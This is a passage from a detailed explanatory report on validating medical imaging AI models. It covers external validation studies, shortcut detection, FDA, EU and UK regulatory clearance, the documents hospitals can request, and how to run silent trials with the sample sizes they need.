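If moving to another hospital made no difference, about half the algorithms would still score lower by chance, so a decrease in 81% of them indicates a real tendency. Some of the decrease may be unrelated to the new hospital, because developers tend to publish the version with the best internal score, and that score is partly luck. The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the decrease.

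The review may also understate the problem, since developers whose models fail elsewhere have less reason to publish. According to *Exploring Model Generalizability*, only 83 of the 6,018 papers reviewed qualified. Some later accounts, however, exaggerate the review's findings. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, cites it for decreases "commonly ranging from 0.05 to 0.15", but about half the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing.

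Newer reviews report smaller drops, but based on less evidence. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median AUC drop of about 0.03, but only six studies qualified, and only four of those reported an AUC. The review also contains errors, such as listing a model for scans of the nasopharynx (the area behind the nose) as a prostate cancer detector.

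Its most useful example is a model that detects neck fractures on CT. On an older group of injured patients, its sensitivity hardly changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. For every 1,000 patients without a fracture, false alarms would rise from 60 to 300. The test used 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* found no significant difference between internal and external tests, with pooled AUCs of 0.86 and 0.84. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, pooled sensitivity was 0.77 in internal tests and 0.73 in external tests, and the interval around the external figure (0.61 to 0.81) includes the internal one. Pooled averages can hide large drops in individual models' performance.

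### The prostate MRI study of 2026

One of the largest recent external validations tested PI-CAI-2B, a model for detecting prostate cancer on MRI. The model was trained on more than 18,000 examinations from 14 countries. Its target was cancer of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, the point at which doctors consider it clinically significant. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI*, and Hall (2026) reports the results in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*.

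The external patients came from three earlier trials.

| Trial | Setting | Patients | Cancer rate assumed in the plan | No biopsy or follow-up result | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Suspected cancer, 11 countries | 476 | 30% | 33% | 0.86 |
| STHLM3-MRI | Screening, Stockholm | 1,108 | 17% | 67% | 0.89 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | Screening, London area | 390 | 4% | 59% | 0.84 |

Much of the design follows the principles above. The patients were consecutive, and the team analysed each trial separately and specified the subgroups (age, image quality and ethnicity) in advance. But the team excluded scans with missing image sequences or part of the prostate out of view, so the results don't show how the model would perform on them.

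The main difficulty was the reference standard, because doctors rarely biopsy a man whose MRI looks normal, so nobody knows how many cancers the radiologists missed. To calculate the AUC, the team planned to simulate the missing results. Each unbiopsied man with a normal MRI would start with a 3% chance of significant cancer, adjusted for his age and blood test. The team would then draw 100 sets of possible results and average the AUCs. In the London trial, a 3% chance would mean about seven cancers among the 229 unbiopsied men, whereas the assumed cancer rate implies about 16. The AUC of 0.84 therefore depends noticeably on that assumption.

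The main result was how often the model agreed with the diagnosis made in ordinary care. The team compared this with an estimate for radiologists, based on an earlier study in which 62 radiologists read 400 other scans. Those radiologists agreed with the diagnosis for 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of men without it. Weighting these figures by PRIME's cancer rate gives 0.3 × 89.5 + 0.7 × 58.1 = 67.5%. The model would pass if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 62.5%, five points below the estimate for radiologists.

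The model's result matched the diagnosis for 83% of the PRIME patients, but the pass mark was too low. A model that classified every man as healthy would have matched the diagnosis for about 70%, with a lower limit of about 66%, and so would have passed. In the London trial, such a model would have matched the diagnosis for about 96%, more than the real model's 87.7%. The AUCs are much better evidence that the model detects cancer, because a model that gave every man the same score would have an AUC of 0.5.

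The choice of threshold also favoured the model. The team used Youden's index to choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, whereas the radiologists' figures for PRIME came from a more cautious threshold that flags many healthy men. In the plan's simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.85 agreed with the diagnosis for 77.2% of patients at Youden's threshold, but for 67.0% at the radiologists' specificity. So about ten points of the model's 15.6-point lead in PRIME could come from the threshold. The team concludes only that the model performed comparably to radiologists, although Hall's article opens by suggesting that it may detect cancer better.

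The two screening trials gave different results when the team used a threshold with higher specificity. In Stockholm, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found a similar number of cancers with about 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The model's sensitivity (73% to 76%) and specificity (88% to 90%) varied little, so the difference may come mostly from how cautious the radiologists were in each trial. A hospital therefore can't assume either result would apply to it. Saha and colleagues call for local validation and continued monitoring.

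### Working out why performance fell

Performance can fall at a new hospital simply because its patients have milder disease. A model that catches 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones will catch a smaller share of all cases at a hospital where a larger proportion are mild.

- In a research set where 80% of cases are severe, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%.
- In a clinic where 30% of cases are severe, it is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%.

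No shortcut is involved, and the model is no worse at detecting either kind of case. But if the clinic observes a sensitivity of 55%, the further drop of 14 points from 69% needs another explanation, which could be chance. With 40 ill patients, the confidence interval extends about 15 points on either side of 55%, so it includes 69%. With 100 ill patients, it extends about 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

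The next step is to calculate the model's sensitivity separately for severe and mild cases at the clinic. If it is still 90% for severe cases but only 40% for mild ones, overall sensitivity is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, and the unexplained drop is entirely in mild disease.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated internal score | Split the original data by patient and test again | The internal score falls too |
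| Case mix | Reweight the original patients to match the new hospital's mix of severity | The reweighted score is close to the new one |
| Shifted scores | Compare the AUC and calibration at both hospitals | The AUC holds, but the predicted risks are too high or too low |
| Image quality | Compare scans of the same patient from both hospitals, or vary the scanner settings | The model does worse on one set of images |
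| Label differences | Have one panel relabel a sample from each hospital | The gap shrinks with the new labels |
| Shortcut | Compare patients with and without the cue, then add or remove it | The model's answer changes with the cue |

It makes sense to check the internal score first because the developer already has the data. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes an eye-disease model that had internal AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 but was right for only 64.7% of 68 patients in a clinic. The developers had included images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. When they split a set of images by patient, the mean AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and the average F1 score fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Much of the apparent drop at the clinic was therefore due to inflated internal scores.

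*How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (2026) applied the case-mix calculation to 11 models that grade liver scarring. At unfamiliar hospitals, the median AUC fell by 19.6 points on a 100-point scale. Differences in the mix of disease stages accounted for a median of 6.0 points, and everything else accounted for 13.7. Human readers could also see the shift, so hidden cues do not necessarily explain all of the remaining drop.

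Patients differ in more than severity. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to find external patients who resemble those in the development data, then scores the prediction model on them separately. At four hospitals, ordinary external validation showed a performance gap that readers would usually count against the model. The results for the matched patients were different, which could change the decision about whether to use the model.

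**Image quality.** Scanning the same patients at two hospitals largely removes differences in disease. Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, tested a model on men who had one scan elsewhere and another at the researchers' own hospital. On the outside scans, the model detected suspicious areas more often when they were larger and when one of the MRI sequences had better quality. It also detected significant cancers more often when the two scans were closer together in time, so changes in the disease may have affected the comparison. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by systematically varying CT settings to test a lung nodule model.

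Two causes of a drop in a model's score can interact. Suppose a new scanner alone lowers the score by 4 points, a new group of annotators alone lowers it by 6, and both together lower it by 14. Shapley values divide the 14 points by averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders. The scanner lowers the score by 4 points if it changes first and by 8 if it changes second, so its share is 6. The annotators lower it by 6 points if they change first and by 10 if they change second, so their share is 8.

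In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When the annotators changed, differences in how they drew the outlines accounted for an average loss of 7.4 points in overlap with the reference. When the hospital changed, differences in scanning accounted for an average loss of 6.5 points. In both cases, the loss varied by more than its average, so a hospital can't use the averages to guess why its own model's performance dropped.

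**Shortcuts.** For the clinic with a sensitivity of 55%, suppose that 80% of mild cases in the research set had a particular side marker on the X-ray. The model caught 65% of the mild cases with the marker and 40% of those without it, or 60% overall. If the clinic doesn't use that marker, the model's expected sensitivity for mild disease there is 40%, which matches the observed figure. The marker would then account for all 14 points. But the patients with the marker may also have had more visible disease, so the tester still has to add and remove the marker on the same images.

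An unexplained drop in performance at another hospital may have causes other than a shortcut, such as differences in case mix or labelling. Vallée points out that all three can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

### Why a pass is not proof

External validation will not reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as identifying pneumothorax by the patient's chest drain. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* gives another example, in which a model that has learned to associate tubes with pneumothorax may raise a false alarm for a patient connected to an ECMO machine, which takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

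Testing at more hospitals won't reveal that a model relies on a cue such as a chest tube unless the cue isn't linked to the disease at some of them. For pneumothorax, the developer needs enough untreated patients at each site to report their results separately. The developer also needs patients who have a tube but no pneumothorax, to check for false alarms.

A model can also pass because the external dataset is too easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes Yu and colleagues on a public breast ultrasound dataset that contained "very straightforward examples". The Radiological Society of North America's summary of their review advises caution when a model scores higher on external data than on internal data, because the external data may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training. Developers who use public datasets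 should therefore include those datasets in the data audit's search for duplicates.

### External validation or repeated local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that developers usually choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. Good results on a few such datasets can't show that the model will work everywhere, or that it will keep working as patients and equipment change.

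One proposal is for each hospital to test the model on its own past patients before using it, then run it on live patients with the output hidden, and repeat the testing regularly. The hospital could also adjust the model to its own data. Local testing would measure things that testing on an outside dataset can't, such as how staff respond to the model's output and whether the benefits justify the cost.

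Their argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital delivers care. They say that if a model predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, we would have to ask how. The argument is weaker for imaging, because a collapsed lung looks much the same in all three cities. A model that detects it in only one city has probably learned something else, unless the images or patients differ greatly.

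Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, agree that one good external result is limited evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They argue that researchers should stop describing models as "externally valid". External tests are still useful, because testing at several hospitals shows how much a model's performance varies between them.

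Local validation alone has two weaknesses. Adjusting a model to a hospital's own patients may cause it to learn local shortcuts, such as relying on differences between departments, as in the pneumonia study, and further tests at the same hospital would not reveal them. Small hospitals may also have too few cases. At a prevalence of 1%, finding the 139 ill patients needed to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would take about 13,900 scans, or roughly nine months at 50 scans a day.

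Much of the more recent literature supports doing both. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was developed, and says researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test a model at each site before using it there and to check it regularly afterward.

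*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the validation to the planned use. Local testing may be enough for a model that one hospital builds for itself, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs testing across institutions. Still, even a hospital building a model only for itself has a reason to test it elsewhere. If the disease and the labels are comparable, a sharp drop in performance on another hospital's scans may be the first sign that the model relies on a shortcut that no local test could reveal. Such a model could later fail at its own hospital when a scanner is replaced.

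## What regulatory clearance shows and what it leaves to the hospital

A regulator, or a certification body working under the regulator's rules, normally has to approve an imaging model before a company can sell it to hospitals. Reviewers look at some of the evidence described earlier, such as results from outside hospitals. But American, European and British rules don't specifically require a company to show which image features its model uses, so a company can legally sell a model that nobody has tested on images with the lungs hidden or a side marker pasted in.

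### Clearance in the United States

MedTech Dive reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and that its total since 1995 had passed 1,400 by March 2026. Radiology accounts for nearly 80% of them. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 radiology devices after the FDA's December 2025 update.

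Most of these devices reached the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate does not have to use AI. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

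A product cleared by comparison with a predicate can have the same weakness as the predicate. If the company that made the first pneumothorax alert tested it mainly on patients with chest drains, a second model could match its results on similar patients and also miss the untreated patients that the first one misses. The FDA's reviewers could see the problem only if the company had recorded which patients had drains.

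Some software that helps doctors make decisions falls outside the FDA's device rules, but imaging models do not. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that software must meet four criteria to be excluded, and the first is that it does not analyse medical images. The FDA loosened some of the other criteria in January 2026.

### What the FDA recommends that companies test

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives the fullest account of the evidence the agency wants. The agency warns that models can learn shortcuts, relying on features specific to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients, and gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. It adds that the resulting errors are hard to find if the test data contain the same confounders as the training data.

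The FDA's main remedy is better test data. The table pairs its recommendations with problems that could remain after a company has followed them.

| Recommendation in the draft | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Use test data from sites that supplied no development data; three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate | A cue that works at every site, such as a chest drain |
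| Report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment | Poor results in a subgroup that nobody recorded |
| Process test data only in ways that match real use | A difference between the test hospitals' images and the buyer's |
| Describe the reference standard, its uncertainty and the rule for unclear cases | A label that is accurate but doesn't match the clinical decision |
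| Where the risk justifies it, test the effect of foreseeable changes in the images | A change that nobody foresaw |

Following these recommendations would catch many shortcuts, particularly those tied to one hospital or scanner. But the recommended tests measure the model's performance in different groups of patients, and the draft's section on validation doesn't call for masking or for adding and removing a cue. A company may still run masking and cue tests and include them in its application.

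Subgroup results may also be too imprecise to reveal a weakness. The FDA recommends including a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup, but a subgroup has to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion only if the company makes a specific claim about it. If a test included ten untreated pneumothoraces and the model found five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 19% to 81%, so a buyer could not tell whether the model misses most of these cases or only a few.

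For models that help doctors interpret images, the FDA typically relies on reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the model. These studies are closer to real use than a test of the model alone, but they can hide the model's reliance on a shortcut. A doctor who notices a collapsed lung that the model missed will correct the error, so the doctor and model together may score well. If the model is instead used to reorder the reading list, the doctor may not open the image and correct the error for hours.

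The draft is not binding, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. The FDA has been slow to finalise it, and put the final version on the lower-priority list in its plans for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Before the draft existed, the FDA had already reviewed more than half of the AI devices it has now authorised.

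### Updates and performance after clearance

A company that retrains a cleared model may need to apply to the FDA again. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Some modifications will still require one, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

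How well such a plan works depends on what the company agrees to measure. Suppose the company may retrain the invented pneumothorax model from earlier, which caught 76 of 80 treated patients and 10 of 20 untreated ones, as long as overall sensitivity does not fall below 86%. A new version that caught all 80 treated patients but only 7 untreated ones would pass with 87%, even though it would miss 13 of the 20 patients who need the alert, up from 10 with the old version. A separate minimum sensitivity for untreated patients would prevent this.

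Even an unchanged model can perform worse if the hospital's patients or scanners change. The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) device, unless the rules for that type of device require one. It may require one for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval. Every manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but these reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the model.

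The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing clinical conditions. It created no new duties, but asked companies and hospitals which measures they use after launch, where they get the data and what prompts them to investigate.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, such as models that draft radiology reports. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the paper's outline of a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper also raises the possibility that a manufacturer would have to monitor the foundation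 model underneath its product as well as the product itself. Another company may change the foundation model, which could affect the shortcuts the product relies on.

| FDA document | Subject | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled device software | Evidence in an application | Draft; the FDA aims to finalise it in fiscal 2027 |
| Predetermined change control plans | Updates agreed in advance | Final; first issued in December 2024, current version from August 2025 |
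| Real-world performance | Measuring devices after launch | Request for comment only; closed on 1 December 2025 |
| Generative AI devices | Risk, testing and monitoring | Discussion paper only; open for comment until 19 October 2026 |
| Clinical decision support software | Which software counts as a device | Final; revised in January 2026 |
| Clinical evaluation of medical software | Evidence that the output is clinically valid | Withdrawn in January 2026 |

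### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a company must put a CE mark on a medical device before selling it. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong answer could do. For these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the company's evidence. Some older products remain on sale under the previous rules, which let companies certify much of this software themselves. The transition period for most of these products runs to the end of 2028, so a buyer should ask which rules a certificate falls under.

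Under European guidance from 2020, the clinical evidence for software should show that its output is associated with the patient's condition, that the software produces this output reliably, and that the output is accurate in the intended patients. The guidance that the FDA withdrew in January 2026 had a similar structure. The first part concerns only the output, so it doesn't test whether the model detects the intended signal. An output of "pneumothorax present" is clearly relevant to a collapsed lung, whether the model found the edge of the lung or a chest drain used to treat it.

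The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including imaging models that a notified body must assess. Companies will have to check their training and test data for biases that could affect health, explain the system's limits to users, and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The bias check resembles the data audit described earlier, but the act doesn't specify tests of which cues a model relies on.

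These duties are not yet in force. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to another National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties may still change for medical devices, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in them mainly through the device rules instead.

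In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still works under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Some diagnostic software falls into the lowest risk class, in which the manufacturer itself declares that its product meets the rules. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The government set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare.

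The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, regulators and the health service work out how to test products that don't fit the existing rules well. Its pilot, which ended in 2025, included a Philips system that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and software from Newton's Tree that monitors other AI tools in hospitals. Taking part does not amount to approval, so a buyer should ask a participating company for the results.

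### What cleared devices have disclosed

Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public FDA summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, meaning tests on data that already existed. Ninety-three devices had no publicly reported multi-site evaluation, and only 17 had results for demographic subgroups. The researchers also trained pneumothorax models at three hospitals, and performance dropped when they tested each model at the other two.

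A larger 2025 review by Daniel Windecker and colleagues covered 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218. Of the 505, fewer than a third had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results by age. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more, but both reviews counted only what companies disclosed, and a buyer who relies on the public summary has the same limited information.

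European buyers often have even less information, because the device rules require a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest risk class. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore searched for published studies of 100 CE-marked radiology products and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. A follow-up published in 2025 found some for about two thirds of 173 products. This is an improvement, though a product needed only one relevant paper to count.

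Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 (about 6%) of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. A recall may mean only a software correction, so the count doesn't show how many products companies withdrew.

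The absence of recalls is weak evidence that a model detects the intended signal. If the model misses an untreated pneumothorax, the hospital sees what looks like an ordinary error. Staff would have to compare many such misses with the cases the model caught before they could see that it was relying on chest drains.

### Hospitals that build or adapt a model

A hospital that builds its own model may not need a regulator's approval, depending on the country.

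In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own device without a CE mark, provided it doesn't transfer the device to another organisation or produce it on an industrial scale. It also has to document the design and performance, publish a declaration, review experience from clinical use, and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The device still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements, but no notified body checks the evidence.

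The rules in the United States are less clear. Imaging software built by a hospital can still count as a device. However, licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice don't have to register as manufacturers, and so normally don't need 510(k) clearance. It is uncertain how far this exemption extends to a hospital network that runs one model at many sites. Such a network should get legal advice before the model affects anyone's care.

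A hospital that picks one of several thresholds offered by the manufacturer is still using the device as intended. If the hospital retrains the model on its own patients' data, it has made a new model, and the manufacturer's clearance and test results no longer cover it. Open models from research groups usually have no clearance, and their licences may forbid clinical use.

Without an outside reviewer, the hospital has to run the whole sequence of checks itself. The people who built the model shouldn't be the only ones to judge it, since they chose the data and may have overlooked the same cue both then and when testing the model. A radiologist and a statistician from outside the team could agree on the pass mark and keep the test images from the developers until the model is final.

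### Documents a buyer should ask for

The table lists what a hospital should request before signing a contract. Only the cue tests in the sixth row directly test what the model relies on, and a company may not have run them. The company may also withhold details of its training data as trade secrets. In that case, the hospital should ask for permission to run masking and marker tests itself.

| Document | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
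|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Which finding, patients and scanners is the model meant for? | Does the model respond to that finding? |
| Full validation report | How well did it perform at each hospital, and were the patients consecutive? | Did a cue common to all the hospitals help it? |
| Subgroup results, with the number of ill patients in each | Does it work in the patients who matter most, such as those without a drain? | Does it fail in a subgroup nobody recorded? |
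| Reference standard and labelling rules | What counted as disease, and who decided? | Did the model learn the disease or something that accompanies it? |
| Training data summary, with disease rates by hospital, scanner and treatment | Which shortcuts could the model have learned? | Which of them does it use? |
| Results of masking, cue-editing and matched-patient tests | Does its answer depend on the cues tested? | Does it depend on a cue nobody suspected? |
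| Version history | Is the version on sale the one the company tested? | Did any later change affect which cues the model uses? |
| Change control plan and terms for notifying customers | What can the company alter without a new review, and will the hospital know in time to retest? | Will a permitted update introduce a new shortcut? |
| Monitoring plan, complaints and recalls | Have other hospitals found failures? | Have failures occurred that nobody noticed? |

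## Running a silent trial in the hospital that will use the model

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, a hospital runs a fixed model on its own patients' scans as they arrive but hides the output from the treating clinicians, so a wrong answer can't affect anyone's care. The trial tests whether the right scans reach the model in the right form, and whether its answers on scans from the hospital's current machines match the patients' true condition. A company's validation report can't establish either. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that hospitals can also use these trials to choose thresholds and check data security.

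The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the installed model on test scans for which the correct outputs are known.
2. Connect it to live scans, and log every eligible scan it fails to analyse.
3. Fix the model's version, image processing and threshold.
4. Hide the output from everyone involved in the patients' care.
5. Establish the true condition of the flagged patients and of a random sample of the unflagged ones.
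6. Review the errors by subgroup and by suspected cue.
7. Apply go, adjust or stop criteria written before the first live scan.

### Checking the installation

For step 1, the hospital needs scans that come with the model's original scores, like the benchmark examinations supplied with PACS-AI. It should compare the installed model's score for each scan with the original score, because an installation fault that halved every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

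Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, ran a similar check on EAGLE, a model that predicts from slides of lung tumours whether they have an EGFR gene mutation, which affects the choice of drug. Before testing EAGLE on data from their own patients, they ran it on 463 public cases and obtained an AUC of 0.89, which they judged to match the published results. This made a faulty installation an unlikely explanation when EAGLE later performed poorly in some groups of patients.

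*Predicting EGFR Mutation in LUAD from Histopathological Whole-Slide Images* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.62 for EAGLE on 200 slides from India. The researchers ran the model with their own scripts, so the low score could reflect differences in image processing, patients, or both.

Even if the model gives the right scores on test scans, live scans may arrive in a different form. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026) give the example of the look-up table in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The table converts the raw pixel values in a stored image into the values a radiologist sees. A model trained on raw values may fail on converted ones.

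*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure of this kind at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model analysed 523 kidney scans from 150 patients and flagged every one.

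The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The original images had been JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model solved most of the problem.

| Version tested | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
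|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With age, side and jpeg conversion | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained on both datasets, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The file format was probably not a shortcut, since nothing suggests that it differed between obstructed and healthy kidneys in the training data. Still, the failure looked much like one caused by a shortcut, so testers should rule out a processing fault before looking for hidden cues.

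The jpeg conversion restored the AUC but not the specificity, which was 32%, compared with 69% in the original test. The model would still have flagged about two thirds of the unobstructed kidneys. The team needed a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients, because it had found the repair by trying changes on the first trial's data.

### Fixing the version and hiding the output

The EAGLE trial is a good example of fixing thresholds in advance. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues ran it at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which had also supplied the training slides (*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, 2025). Patients there have a rapid EGFR test, which takes about two days and uses up scarce tissue, followed by full genetic sequencing, which takes two to three weeks. The team wanted to know how many rapid tests EAGLE could replace.

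The team used two thresholds. A score below the lower one counts as negative and a score above the upper one as positive, and in either case the patient skips the rapid test. Patients with scores in between still have the test. The team chose three pairs of thresholds using earlier slides, then applied them unchanged to live slides from May to August 2024. Of the 315 slides processed, the analysis covered only the 197 samples from the original tumour site, because EAGLE had done worse on tumours that had spread.

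The AUC was 0.890. Each table cell gives the result on the earlier slides, then the live result. The last two columns cover the whole workflow, including the rapid tests that would remain.

| Thresholds | Rapid tests avoided | Negative results that were correct | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 25% → 18% | 95.4% → 97.1% | 99.1% → 100% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 39% → 37% | 95.2% → 97.0% | 98.1% → 98.4% |
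| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% → 43% | 95.2% → 96.3% | 98.1% → 98.4% |

For the rapid test alone, the corresponding historical figures were 95.4% and 98.8%. Campanella and colleagues conclude that the new workflow is no worse, but 197 samples are too few to be sure. With the last pair of thresholds, the confidence interval for correct negatives is 93.0% to 99.2%, so the workflow could be slightly worse than the rapid test. The published intervals for correct positives can't be used, because they repeat the intervals for correct negatives and some don't contain the figure they describe.

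A silent trial takes a lot of software to run. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a reusable system of the same name that three institutions have installed to test EAGLE. The system regularly searches a hospital's records for eligible slides and sends each one to the model. It gives each job a key based on the slide and the model's name and version, so it doesn't analyse a slide twice when searches overlap. It also logs failures and lets staff attach later results, such as sequencing, to the right prediction. The paper reports no accuracy figures from the three sites.

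The key would not change if someone altered the image processing without changing the model's version number. A change of file format was enough to ruin the kidney model, so the version the hospital records should also cover the image-processing software.

To hide the model's output, the hospital has to switch off alerts, keep scores out of the image archive, and leave the order of the reading list unchanged. In Toronto, a separate research team recorded the predictions while the clinical team treated patients as usual.

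### How many scans the trial needs

Rearranging the earlier formula for the confidence interval gives the number of diseased patients needed:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025 = 138.3, which rounds up to the 139 patients mentioned earlier. At 2% prevalence, finding them takes 139 ÷ 0.02 = 6,950 scans, or 70 days at 100 scans a day.

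A subgroup needs as many diseased patients as the whole trial to give an equally precise result. The table assumes the same hospital and a sensitivity of 90% in each group.

| Share of diseased patients in the subgroup | Number after 70 days | Margin of error | Time to reach 139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 139 | ±5 points | 70 days |
| 20% | 28 | ±11 points | 348 days |
| 5% | 7 | about ±22 points | 3.8 years |

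The formula is unreliable with very few patients, and it fails when the model catches every case. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls in the second trial, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. That figure comes from only six scans of obstructed kidneys, and an exact calculation gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/6), or 54%. For children with both kidneys swollen, the 100% is based on a single scan, and the lower limit is 2.5%. These results can't support the team's conclusion that the model is safe in every subgroup.

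The second kidney trial also had only 28 patients with obstructed kidneys, who supplied 75 scans in total. The team treated the scans as independent, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow, even those for all patients in the trial.

A hospital that can't wait years to see enough patients from a rare subgroup can pool results with other hospitals or add stored scans from past patients. Stored scans make the estimate of sensitivity more precise, but they don't test the live connection and may come from older machines.

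### Finding out which unflagged patients were ill

The sample size calculation assumes that the hospital learns the true condition of every patient. Suppose the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in the 6,950 scans. It flags 125 of the 139 diseased patients and 681 healthy ones, leaving 6,144 patients unflagged, including 14 with the disease. If the hospital investigates only the flagged patients, it will find the 125 cases but none of the 14 that the model missed, so the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

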